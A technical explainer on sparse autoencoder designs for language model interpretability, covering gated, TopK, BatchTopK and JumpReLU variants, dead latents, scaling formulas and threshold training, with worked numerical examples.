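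The repair eliminated shrinkage but raised the loss recovered only slightly, so most of the gap between the standard and gated SAEs remained. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that the gated design helps mainly by learning better encoder and decoder directions.

In Bal's toy experiment, by contrast, correcting the values separately for each input closed most of the gap. But L1 training still seems to have affected the decoder directions. The toy network represented 22 concepts well. At an L0 of about 4, TopK SAEs had a closely matching decoder direction for all 22, while L1-trained SAEs had one for 77% of them on average.

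Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tested the dictionaries separately from the encoders. They replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with gradient pursuit, a search algorithm that builds a sparse combination of decoder directions step by step. The gated SAEs' dictionaries had a "small but real" advantage at most levels of sparsity. However, the best standard dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, was about as good as the best gated one, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20. A weak L1 penalty can therefore produce a good dictionary, but the resulting SAE's encoder uses many latents per input.

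The gated encoders also came much closer than the standard encoders to the search algorithm's accuracy. This suggests that much of the gain comes from how the encoder chooses latents, and less from the dictionary.

Part of that better choice may come from the thresholds rather than the directions. The rescale-and-shift test can't separate the two effects, because it froze the offsets that determine when each latent switches on, along with everything else. Standard SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents. A latent with a value of 0.02 adds almost nothing to the L1 penalty or the reconstruction, but it counts as much towards L0 as one with a value of 5. A gated SAE's threshold sets such weak latents to zero.

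Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that setting all of a standard SAE's weak activations to zero after training might close some of the gap with gated SAEs. They list this as a limitation and give no results for it. In the residual stream at Gemma's layer 20, such a cutoff would have to remove two thirds of the standard SAE's active latents, with almost no loss of accuracy, to match the gated SAE.

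## TopK sparse autoencoders: a fixed number of active latents

A gated SAE still needs an L1 penalty to train its gate. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues published a design with no sparsity penalty. Its encoder keeps the k largest pre-activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. The researcher chooses k before training, so L0 no longer depends on the balance between two terms in the loss.

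The TopK rule is a decade older than SAEs for language models. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced it to study the effect of sparsity alone, because earlier methods had combined sparsity with penalties, activation functions and sampling steps.

### How the rule works

In the notation used for the standard SAE, the TopK SAE is

f = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

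loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Suppose that an SAE has four latents, that k = 2, and that the pre-activations on two tokens are:

- token A: (5.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1)
- token B: (3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 0.1)

TopK keeps 5.0 and 0.2 on token A, and 3.0 and 2.5 on token B. The cutoff therefore lies between 0.1 and 0.2 on token A and between 2.0 and 2.5 on token B. TopK is thus a kind of JumpReLU in which all latents share one threshold that changes from input to input. In a gated SAE, each latent has its own threshold, which is the same on every input.

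The encoder has no offset b_enc. Gao and colleagues tried adding one and found it made no difference to the final error. Their code also applies a ReLU, so L0 could in principle fall below k, but they report that the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive for reasonable values of k. Some later versions differ. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which uses TopK to avoid shrinkage, ranks pre-activations by absolute value, so a strongly negative one can take one of the k places.

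During training, the reconstruction error sends gradients only to the k latents that the encoder kept, so each input updates the encoder rows and decoder directions of those latents and no others. The choice of latents has no gradient of its own, for the same reason that L0 has none. The SAE still learns which latents to keep, because the same number determines a latent's rank and its value. If an active latent's value is too low, the gradient raises it, and the latent then ranks higher on similar inputs.

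The loss has no penalty that shrinks active values. In the earlier derivation, a latent with true value a settled at a − λ/2. Here λ is 0, so the latent settles at a. TopK removes the bias that the penalty causes, but not the regression dilution that Wright and Sharkey described.

Without a penalty, an SAE also can't lower its loss by doubling the length of its decoder directions and halving its latent values, so fixing the directions at length 1 is optional. Gao and colleagues still do so because it slightly lowers the error. This may be because TopK compares the values of different latents. If one latent's direction were half as long and its values twice as large, it would be among the k largest more often without contributing any more to the reconstruction.

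Setting L0 directly saves a lot of trial and error. With an L1 penalty, a researcher who wants an L0 of 32 has to train several SAEs with different values of λ and hope that one comes close. The small, fixed number of active latents also reduces the compute needed to train large SAEs. Only the encoder's first multiplication has to involve every latent, and Gao and colleagues calculate that skipping the inactive latents everywhere else could make training up to six times more efficient.

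### Testing whether the values are too small

To check that TopK prevents shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept the decoder and the set of active latents for each input fixed, and refined only the values of those latents. Bal later applied the same kind of test to a toy network.

In standard SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, refinement raised the values on average. In TopK SAEs, it changed the values less and raised them about as much as it lowered them. Refinement noticeably improved the reconstructions of both designs, so the TopK encoder's values are also imprecise, but not systematically too low.

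Refining the latent values of the standard SAEs closed only part of the gap between them and the TopK SAEs. The refined values were the best possible for the active latents and decoder directions, so the rest of the gap must come from which latents were active or from the directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they corrected the values of standard SAEs with their rescale-and-shift method.

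The gated SAE experiments left open how much a standard SAE would improve if its many weak activations were set to zero after training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that training with a weak L1 penalty and then applying TopK or a fixed threshold was sometimes better than training with a stronger penalty to reach a similar L0. Some of the standard SAE's disadvantage therefore comes from weak activations that a researcher can remove without retraining.

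### Preventing dead latents

A latent in a TopK SAE can die in two ways. Its pre-activation may be negative on every input, as in a standard SAE, or it may be positive but never among the k largest. In both cases its weights get no gradient from the reconstruction error. Makhzani and Frey addressed this problem in 2013 by starting with a larger k and lowering it during training.

Gao and colleagues rely mainly on two other measures. First, they initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially detects the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. The two matrices can then diverge during training.

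Second, they add an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents something to learn. Let e = x − x̂ be the part of the input that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The training code takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and decodes their values into an estimate ê of that missing part. The extra loss is

(1/32) × ‖e − ê‖²

The gradient of the auxiliary loss moves the dead latents towards whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct, so the dead latents can become useful and be selected among the top k again. The loss adds only about 10% to training compute, because the encoder has already computed the pre-activations.

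The death rate of up to 90% mentioned earlier came from a 2-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-2 small without either measure. With both measures, only 7% of latents were dead in the 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4. These figures don't give the exact size of the improvement because they come from different models, but wider SAEs usually have more dead latents.

The recipe works less well on some other kinds of model. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with identical settings on many models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Simon et al. traced the difference to activation vectors whose average is large compared with how much they vary.

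Suppose one coordinate of the activation vector is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate gets +10 from it on every input, and one with a weight of −0.01 gets −10. The other coordinates together typically add or subtract only about 1, so the first latent's pre-activation is always positive and the second's is always negative. The latents with the largest positive weights on the large coordinate therefore fill all k places.

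Simon and colleagues derive how many latents are dead before training starts. Let r be the length of the average activation vector divided by the overall size of the variation around it. On a sample of 100,000 inputs, the share of latents whose pre-activation is never positive is about

Φ(−4.26 / r)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The share is close to zero when r is 1, about 20% when r is 5 and about 42% when r is 20. Competition makes things much worse. With 8,192 latents, k = 64 and r = 5, a similar formula implies that about 94% of latents never reach the top 64. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, r predicted the ranking of initial death rates well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for latents that never reached the top k.

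Many of the latents that miss the top k because other latents have larger values become active again early in training, as those larger values fall. Latents whose pre-activations are always negative recover only when b_dec has learned the average activation vector, which is slow if that vector is large. The auxiliary loss doesn't help them because it also passes their pre-activations through a ReLU, which gives them no gradient. In a middle layer of ESM3, another protein model, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without the auxiliary loss and about 25% with it.

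The remedy is to set b_dec to the centre of the activations before training. This kept the number of dead latents in that ESM3 layer near zero, even without the auxiliary loss. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents also captured more known biological concepts (100 of 187) than an uncentred one with 8,192 latents (73). OpenAI's recipe already includes this step, which may partly explain the 7%, although Gao and colleagues don't list it among their main measures against dead latents.

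Centring the activations doesn't always prevent dead latents. In the genomic model Evo1, four directions out of 4,096 account for 99% of the variation in the activations. Only latents aligned with those four can rank in the top k, and about 58% of latents were still dead after training. Rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in all directions fixed this.

### Scaling with width and k

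With few dead latents, the error of a TopK SAE depends on its width and k in a regular way. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 until they stopped improving, then fitted a formula to the normalised error. For width n, and with ln k standing for the natural logarithm of k, it comes to about

error = 0.61 × k^0.26 × n^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 × k^−0.085

The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider, and it shrinks faster when k is larger. Doubling the width cuts it by 11% at k = 32 and by 14% at k = 128. The second term doesn't depend on width, so it is the error that would remain in an infinitely wide SAE. It is about 0.20 at k = 32 and 0.18 at k = 128.

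Together, the two terms predict that the error falls slowly. Increasing the number of latents from 32,768 to 131,072 lowers it from 0.47 to 0.42 at k = 32, and from 0.39 to 0.34 at k = 128. The formula holds only when k is small compared with the length of the activation vector, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that length.

Gao and colleagues unexpectedly found that some error would remain however wide the SAE was. They suggest that activations may contain structure that isn't a sum of sparse directions or, in the extreme case, noise. If so, some of the error doesn't come from undiscovered concepts, and adding latents won't remove it.

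Wider SAEs also need more training data. Doubling the width requires about 1.5 times as many tokens on GPT-2 small and slightly more on GPT-4. Gao and colleagues point out that this rate can't hold indefinitely, because each latent would eventually be trained on almost no examples. At a fixed k, an SAE also needs more latents to reach the same error on a larger language model.

The 16-million-latent SAE was the largest in the study. The team trained it on 40 billion tokens but lacked the compute to continue until the error stopped falling. With this SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimates that a full map of the concepts in a leading model might take billions or trillions of latents. It also reports that many of the 16 million latents were hard to interpret, and some activated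 in no clear pattern.

### Using a different k after training

A TopK SAE ranks all its latents on every input, so one trained with k = 32 can later be run with k = 64 or 128. Gao and colleagues varied k in trained SAEs and measured the reconstruction error. It fell as they raised k to its training value and slightly beyond, then rose substantially. The effect on the language model's predictions was milder.

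They describe this as a form of overfitting to k. It probably happens because latents ranked below k-th place on a given input don't affect the reconstruction during training, so they receive no gradient that would adjust their values to improve it. Including them later adds contributions that the SAE was never trained to control.

Their remedy, Multi-TopK, trains on more than one value of k at once. If L(k) is the reconstruction error with k active latents, the loss is

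L(k) + L(4k)/8

With k = 32, this is the error with 32 latents plus an eighth of the error with 128. Latents ranked 33 to 128 now get a gradient too. With this change, the error kept falling as Gao and colleagues added more latents, over the whole range they tested, but the error at the original k was slightly higher than with ordinary TopK training.

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) extended the idea with HierarchicalTopK, described in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*. The method's loss is the average error over every number of active latents from 1 to 128. This adds little computation, because the reconstruction with 33 latents is the reconstruction with 32 plus one more term. In their implementation, a training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for an equally optimised TopK SAE.

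They trained one such SAE with 65,536 latents on a layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. It reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs trained separately for k = 32, 64 and 128. It did not show the small loss of accuracy that Gao and colleagues saw with Multi-TopK. Its latents got almost the same automatic interpretability score at k = 128 as at k = 32, whereas the ordinary TopK SAE with k = 128 scored lower than the one with k = 32. The results cover only one language model, and no human raters checked the scores.

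Balagansky and colleagues also found that when they ran an SAE trained at k = 128 with a smaller k, many latents dropped to activating on fewer than one token in 100,000. When only 32 latents can be active, those that usually rank between 33rd and 128th rarely activate, so much of the dictionary goes unused.

### Latents close to the cutoff

A hard cutoff also makes some latents unreliable. On token B in the example, the latent with a pre-activation of 2.5 is active and the one with 2.0 is not. If a slightly different wording changed these values to 2.2 and 2.3, the second latent would be active instead of the first, even though the evidence for each concept had barely changed.

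Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this matters. They paraphrased texts and checked whether the latents active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. They used TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, with three widths and three values of k. Among rare latents, which they define as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the share that stayed active fell from 64.5% at k = 32 to 49.7% at k = 128. Width made almost no difference. At the largest width, the reconstruction error improved from 1.35 to 0.89 over the same range of k, so choosing k by reconstruction alone would have favoured the less reliable SAE.

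Huang and colleagues attribute this to crowding near the cutoff. At k = 32, the k-th and next-largest pre-activations were within 0.01 of each other on about 10% of inputs, compared with 54% at k = 128. The active latents nearest the cutoff became inactive on the paraphrase 94% of the time, compared with less than 1% for those furthest above it. An extra training loss keeps active latents ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. Adding it raised the share of rare latents that stayed active by about 9 percentage points.

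Crowding can't explain every loss, though. Huang and colleagues note that at large k the k-th largest pre-activation is often negative, contrary to what Gao and colleagues saw at "reasonable" values of k. In those cases, a latent switches off because its own pre-activation drops below zero, not because other latents displace it. Some latents should switch off anyway, since a latent for a particular word shouldn't respond to a synonym. The SAEs were also trained on at most 10 million tokens, whereas OpenAI's needed hundreds of millions or billions to converge.

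### BatchTopK: sharing the budget between tokens

TopK keeps exactly k latents for every token, regardless of how much the activation vector contains. In the example, where k is 2, token A has only one strong latent, so TopK also keeps a weak one at 0.2. Token B has three strong latents, so TopK drops one at 2.0. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and say it would be better to fix the average number of active latents than the number on each token.

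In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) rank the pre-activations of a whole batch of tokens together. For a batch of B tokens, the encoder keeps the B × k largest values, regardless of which tokens they come from. The rest of the training, including the auxiliary loss for dead latents, is the same as for TopK.

If tokens A and B form a batch and k = 2, there are four places to fill. BatchTopK gives them to 5.0, 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0, so A has one active latent and B has three. The average is still two. If the decoder directions are at right angles and the pre-activations are the true values, each dropped latent adds the square of its value to the error:

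| | Kept on A | Kept on B | Error on A | Error on B | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 5.0, 0.2 | 3.0, 2.5 | 0.02 | 4.01 | 4.03 |
| BatchTopK | 5.0 | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Before BatchTopK, *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* used batch statistics to control sparsity by limiting how often each hidden unit is active. BatchTopK fixes only the total number of active latents across a batch, without limiting how many are active for each token or how often each latent is active.

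Ranking a whole batch together would be awkward after training because a token's active latents would depend on which other tokens were in the batch, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold after training. They take the smallest positive value that BatchTopK keeps in each of a number of batches and average these minimums. A latent is then active if its pre-activation exceeds this average. In the example, the smallest kept value is 2.0. If the average over many batches were 1.8, A and B would keep the same latents as before, and a token whose largest pre-activation was 1.7 would have no active latents.

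Replacing ordinary TopK selection with a fixed threshold after training seems to do little harm. Balagansky and colleagues compared the two at the same average L0 of 64. With the threshold, the share of variance explained rose by about 0.001 for a BatchTopK SAE and fell from 0.858 to 0.851 for a TopK SAE.

Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with k set to 16, 32 or 64. BatchTopK generally had a lower reconstruction error than TopK at the same average L0, and it damaged the language model's predictions less. The comparison with JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma gave mixed results. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test whether the latents were interpretable, but they argue that BatchTopK latents should be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the two designs are very similar.

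The SAEs used the extra freedom, with the number of active latents ranging from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. The clearest group with few active latents was the special marker that begins each text, which carries almost no information. This fits the idea that simple inputs need fewer latents, but the marker is an easy case and doesn't show that the number of latents tracks complexity among ordinary words.

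In Balagansky and colleagues' tests, BatchTopK also depended less on its training value of k. An SAE trained at k = 128 kept improving as they raised the average L0 to 512. They attribute this to the number of active latents varying from token to token during training. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of how latents change over the course of a text, uses BatchTopK for every SAE it trains.

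A possible drawback of sharing one budget across the batch is that it favors latents with naturally large values. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "activation lottery", in which rare but very strong latents crowd out weaker ones that may be more informative. Its alternative method first picks a small pool of latents that are strong across the whole batch, then applies BatchTopK within that pool.

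On a layer of Pythia-160M, small pools made it easier to use a few latents to predict concepts chosen in advance, but gave somewhat higher reconstruction error than BatchTopK. The evidence for the lottery itself is incomplete. Oozeer and colleagues built synthetic data with rare, strong concepts and frequent, weak ones to test it directly. BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance, while training with the restricted pools was unstable and did much worse, so they postponed measuring which concepts each method had found. Minimising squared error also requires favouring large values, since dropping a value of 5 adds 100 times as much error as dropping a value of 0.5. A pool that favours frequent latents would tend to exclude ones like the Arabic-script latent, which is valuable because it responds to something rare.

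BatchTopK applies the same fixed threshold to every latent, even though a value of 1.8 may be strong evidence for one concept and ordinary interference for another. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that this threshold can be too high for some latents and too low for others at the same time, and that training can't correct it directly because no gradient reaches it.

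## JumpReLU sparse autoencoders: a learned threshold for each latent

In July 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a way to train a separate threshold for each latent by gradient descent. Their design, the JumpReLU SAE, also replaces the L1 penalty with a penalty on L0, the number of active latents.

They start from the problem that gated SAEs also address: with a ReLU, an offset low enough to filter out interference also lowers a latent's value when its concept is present. The JumpReLU function avoids this side effect:

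JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

The rest of the network is the same as in a standard SAE, so the design adds only one parameter per latent, its threshold θ.

### Earlier uses of the function

Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014) used this function in autoencoders for images, before it was named JumpReLU, in *Zero-Bias Autoencoders and the Benefits of Co-Adapting Features*. They had noticed that hidden units usually learn large negative offsets, and argued that this happens because the units both select which weight vectors take part in a reconstruction and set their coefficients. A threshold separates these two roles. In most of their experiments, every unit had a threshold of 1.0 during training. After training, they removed the threshold and used a plain ReLU with no offset.

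Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019) named the function in *JumpReLU*. They used it to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images with changes that people don't notice but that make the classifier give a wrong answer. They replaced the ReLUs in trained networks with JumpReLUs, using one threshold for the whole network, so that small disturbances would often fall below it. Against one attack, this raised a classifier's accuracy from 60% to 70%. The replacement also reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

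In both cases the researchers chose the threshold by hand. A gated SAE with shared weights computes the same function, but it learns the threshold indirectly, through an extra term in its loss.

### Why the threshold gets no gradient

The loss of a JumpReLU SAE is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × L0

The penalty depends on whether a latent is active, but not on its value, so it doesn't shrink active latents. Training θ is difficult because, on any single input, a slight change in θ almost never switches a latent on or off. The slope of the loss with respect to θ is therefore zero or undefined, like the slope of L0.

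The average loss over many inputs does have a slope that gradient descent could follow. Pre-activations vary from input to input, so even a small rise in θ switches the latent off on a few of them. For example, if one input in a thousand has a pre-activation between 0.30 and 0.31, raising θ from 0.30 to 0.31 lowers the average L0 by 0.001.

### The slope of the average loss

Suppose that θ rises by a tiny amount δ. The latent switches off on the inputs whose pre-activation lies between θ and θ + δ. If p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at θ, these inputs make up a share p(θ)δ of the total. On each of them, two things change:

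- L0 falls by 1, so the penalty falls by λ.
- The reconstruction loses θd, where d is the latent's decoder direction, because the latent's value was about θ. Let r be the part of the input that the other latents and the decoder's offset leave unexplained. The squared error rises from ‖r − θd‖² to ‖r‖².

Call this rise in error C. Expanding the squares gives

C = 2θ d · r − θ²‖d‖²

The slope of the average loss is then

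(E[C | z = θ] − λ) × p(θ)

where E[C | z = θ] is the average of C over inputs whose pre-activation is exactly θ. If dropping the latent at its threshold adds less than λ to the error on average, the slope is negative and training raises θ. If it adds more than λ, training lowers θ. The threshold settles where the two are equal.

The density p(θ) multiplies both terms, so it affects how fast θ moves but not where it settles. If no pre-activations fall near the threshold, the slope is zero and θ doesn't move.

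Rajamanoharan and colleagues write C more compactly as 2θ d · (x − x̂). The two expressions are equal if a latent exactly at its threshold counts as half active, because x − x̂ is then r − θd/2.

The L0 penalty gives no gradient to the encoder or decoder weights, so only the reconstruction loss trains them, as in a TopK SAE. The learned thresholds control sparsity.

### Estimating the slope from a batch

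In a finite batch, almost no pre-activation equals θ exactly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use the inputs whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around θ. This is a form of kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate a density from a sample. If the window has width ε and the batch has N inputs, the estimated slope is

(1/(Nε)) × the sum of [2θ d · (x − x̂) − λ] over the inputs in the window

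The factor 1/(Nε) turns a count into a density. If 8 of 4,096 inputs fall in a window of width 0.001, the estimated density is 8/(4,096 × 0.001), or about 2.

Training software computes gradients with the chain rule, which multiplies the derivatives of successive steps. To make it produce this estimate, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace two derivatives that are otherwise zero or undefined. This kind of substitution is called a straight-through estimator. For an input in the window, the substitutes are:

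- −θ/ε for the derivative of the latent's value with respect to θ
- −1/ε for the derivative of the latent's contribution to L0 with respect to θ

Both derivatives are zero outside the window. When θ rises past a pre-activation, the latent's value jumps from θ to 0, and its contribution to L0 jumps from 1 to 0. The formulas replace each jump with a ramp of width ε, which gives slopes of −θ/ε and −1/ε.

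The slope of the squared error with respect to the latent's value is −2d · (x − x̂). Multiplying it by −θ/ε gives 2θ d · (x − x̂)/ε, and the penalty adds −λ/ε. Averaging the sum of these two terms over the batch gives exactly the kernel estimate above. The SAE still applies the true JumpReLU function when it computes its output, so the substitutes affect only training.

The bandwidth ε trades noise against bias. With a batch of 4,096, a bandwidth of 0.001 and a density of 2, about 8 inputs per batch affect a latent's threshold. For a rare latent with a density of 0.01, only about one such input appears every 24 batches, so the estimate is very noisy. A wider window includes more inputs, but in some of them the latent is well above or below its threshold θ. Switching the latent on or off there would change the error by a different amount than at θ, which biases the estimate.

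Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a range of values and chose ε = 0.001 for activations scaled to have a mean squared length of 1. They also found that smooth windows that give more weight to inputs near θ worked about as well as the rectangular one.

### A check on one latent

The simplest case is a single latent whose decoder direction has length 1, with an input that lies exactly along it. Let a be the concept's true value, and suppose that the pre-activation equals a. If the latent is active with value f, the loss is

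(a − f)² + λ

This is lowest at f = a, where it equals λ. If the latent is inactive, the loss is a². The latent should therefore be active, with its full value, when a² exceeds λ, so the best threshold is √λ. For example, it is 0.2 when λ is 0.04.

An L1 penalty could also switch the latent off below 0.2, but this would require a λ of 0.4, which would lower every active value by 0.2:

| True value | Output with L0, λ = 0.04 | Output with L1, λ = 0.4 |
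|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.8 |

In signal processing, the L0 rule is called hard thresholding and the L1 rule is called soft thresholding. *Coherence Analysis of Iterative Thresholding Algorithms* (2009) defines both rules for positive and negative values, while the SAE versions keep only positive values.

The estimated gradient should also vanish at θ = √λ. An input just above θ has an active latent and a perfect reconstruction, so x − x̂ is zero and the input contributes −λ to the sum. An input just below θ has an inactive latent, so x − x̂ is about θd and the input contributes 2θ² − λ. In a narrow window around θ, about half the inputs fall on each side, so the average contribution is θ² − λ, which is zero at θ = √λ.

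With λ = 0.04 and θ = 0.2, the inputs above the threshold each contribute −0.04 to the slope estimate, and those below it each contribute +0.04. The average is zero, which is the correct slope, although no single input gives that value. At θ = 0.1 the average is −0.03, so training raises the threshold, and at θ = 0.3 it is +0.05, so training lowers it.

The same example shows how a wide window causes bias. If ε is 0.04, the window runs from 0.18 to 0.22. If 60% of the pre-activations in this window are below 0.2, the average contribution at θ = 0.2 is about +0.006 instead of zero, and the threshold settles near 0.19.

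If every latent were as isolated as this one, √λ would be the best threshold for all of them, but interference between latents makes their best thresholds differ. Suppose that when a latent's pre-activation is θ, the part of the input that the other latents leave unreconstructed has an average length of only 0.8θ along its direction. Dropping the latent then increases the squared error by an average of 1.6θ² − θ², or 0.6θ². The best threshold is the θ at which this increase equals λ, which is about 0.26 when λ = 0.04. A latent whose pre-activations are less reliable thus gets a higher threshold. BatchTopK can't provide this because all its latents share one threshold.

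### An earlier attempt: ProLU

Before JumpReLU was applied to SAEs, *ProLU* (Taggart, 2024) proposed an SAE activation function with a learned threshold. The function outputs the pre-activation m if both m and m + b are positive, and 0 otherwise. When the learned offset b is negative, this is a JumpReLU with a threshold of −b. Taggart wanted the offset to suppress noise without also lowering the values of active latents.

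ProLU and JumpReLU train the threshold differently. Taggart tested two substitute gradients for b in ProLU, one equal to 1 whenever the latent is active and the other equal to m. Both give weight to inputs far above the threshold. If a latent has a value of 5 and a threshold of 0.2, moving the threshold slightly doesn't change the loss. The JumpReLU method gives that input no weight, but ProLU's substitutes give it a weight of 1 or 5. They give no weight to inputs just below the threshold, which supply half the data for the JumpReLU estimate. ProLU's gradients therefore don't estimate the slope of the average loss.

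ProLU also keeps the L1 penalty. It still gave a better sparsity-fidelity curve than standard SAEs, but Taggart wasn't sure why. He had found the second gradient by experiment and derived a justification afterwards. He suspected the gains might come from gradients that happened to point towards a lower L0, rather than from the more accurate values that had motivated the design. Rajamanoharan and colleagues left ProLU out of their comparisons because Gao and colleagues had already found it less accurate than gated and TopK SAEs at the same sparsity.

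### Training and setting L0

Training a JumpReLU SAE takes little compute. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas a gated SAE runs its decoder twice. The encoder treats each latent separately, so it doesn't need the partial sort that TopK uses to find the largest pre-activations. The loss has no auxiliary term, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few dead latents even though they never reset any.

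Their code trains the logarithm of θ, so that θ is always positive. It also applies a ReLU to the pre-activations before the JumpReLU. This doesn't change the output, but it keeps negative pre-activations out of the gradient estimate when θ is so small that the window extends below zero.

One disadvantage compared with TopK is that the researcher can set L0 only indirectly, through λ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer an alternative penalty that aims for a target T:

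λ × (L0/T − 1)²

The same substitute derivatives work for this penalty, which raises thresholds when L0 is above T and lowers them when L0 is below T. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained with λ = 1 ended close to their target L0, and their sparsity-fidelity curve was similar to that of SAEs trained with the original loss.

As written, this penalty applies to each input separately. If T is 60 and two tokens have 20 and 100 active latents, both incur a penalty even though their average is 60. The formula therefore discourages the variation between tokens that fixed thresholds allow. Applying the penalty to the batch average would avoid this.

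Training can also miss the target L0. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs with a target L0 of 256 while adding random noise to the pre-activations. At the two highest noise levels, L0 ended at 122 and 203, because the noise pushed pre-activations below their thresholds faster than the penalty could lower the thresholds. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, instead keeps the ordinary penalty and adjusts λ automatically during training until L0 reaches the target.

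The original training method has worked on large models. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, uses the same L0 penalty and gradient estimator. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with a bandwidth of 0.001, λ = 1 and a target L0. Simon and colleagues used the same settings with a target L0 of 64.

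Others have found it hard to use. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a practitioner's account, describes runs in which L0 hardly fell and changing λ seemed to have no effect for about the first billion tokens. The runs needed about 2 billion tokens in total, and the method never worked on toy models.

The original settings may explain some of the delay. Thresholds start at 0.001, and the learning rate is 0.00007. The Adam optimiser moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at most per step, on average. The parameter is the logarithm of θ, so raising θ from 0.001 to 0.05 takes at least about 56,000 steps. With batches of 4,096, that is about 230 million tokens, even if every step raises θ. Noisy estimates from a narrow window would slow it further.

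Results on synthetic data also suggest that the settings are part of the problem. *SynthSAEBench* kept the original training procedure but set both the initial threshold and the bandwidth to 1.0. Its JumpReLU SAEs then performed well and had few dead latents. The best settings depend on the scale of the data, so a bandwidth that suits activations of length 1 may be far too narrow for a toy model with larger values.

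### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's recipe of January 2025 changes several parts of the method at once. It replaces the L0 penalty with the team's earlier tanh penalty, weighted by decoder length:

λ × the sum of tanh(4 × f × ‖d‖)

This penalty changes smoothly with a latent's value f, unlike L0, so its gradient also reaches the encoder and decoder weights. Training can then reduce L0 by changing those weights as well as the thresholds.

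At Anthropic's settings, the penalty causes almost no shrinkage. Anthropic suggests a λ of about 20, for activations scaled to an average length of √n, where n is the number of coordinates. By the earlier calculation, an isolated latent with a direction of length 1 is worth keeping only if its value exceeds √20, or about 4.5. At that value, the penalty's slope is practically zero. The penalty does push a latent with a value of 0.2 strongly towards zero.

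Anthropic also uses a much wider window. Its ε = 2 is about 3% of the average length of the activation vector if n is 4,096, compared with 0.1% in DeepMind's recipe. More inputs therefore affect each threshold, but the gradient estimate is more biased.

A further term, the pre-act loss, reduces the number of dead latents by giving them a gradient. Whenever a latent is inactive, it adds a tiny penalty proportional to the gap between the latent's threshold and its pre-activation. *Sparse but Wrong* describes a version that applies this penalty to dead latents, lowering their thresholds and raising their pre-activations until they become active again.

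Anthropic also sets the encoder's initial offsets so that about 10,000 latents are active on each input at the start of training, then increases λ steadily throughout. Its researchers consider the initial offsets important for avoiding dead latents.

According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, these changes fix the practical problems. L0 responds when λ changes, training needs far fewer tokens, and the method works on toy models. In one toy model, L0 also tended to settle at the true number of active concepts over a range of λ values, though less consistently than with an L1 penalty. It isn't clear which change matters most, since Anthropic didn't test them all separately. The tanh penalty probably helps early in training, when many latents are weakly active, because it can switch them off even if their thresholds don't rise.

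### Penalising high-frequency latents

Like TopK SAEs, JumpReLU SAEs have more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs do. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind explain that the L0 penalty does nothing to prevent this. A latent that is active on 10% of tokens adds as much to the average L0 as a hundred latents that are each active on 0.1%. Training therefore favours the frequent latent if it reduces the reconstruction error more than the hundred rare ones do together.

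The straight-through estimator can handle other penalties based on whether latents are active, so researchers added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. In effect, a latent active on a share q of tokens receives a penalty of q + q²/q₀, where the researcher chooses q₀. With q₀ = 0.1, this is only 1% more than the L0 penalty for a latent active on 0.1% of tokens, but four times the L0 penalty for one active on 30%.

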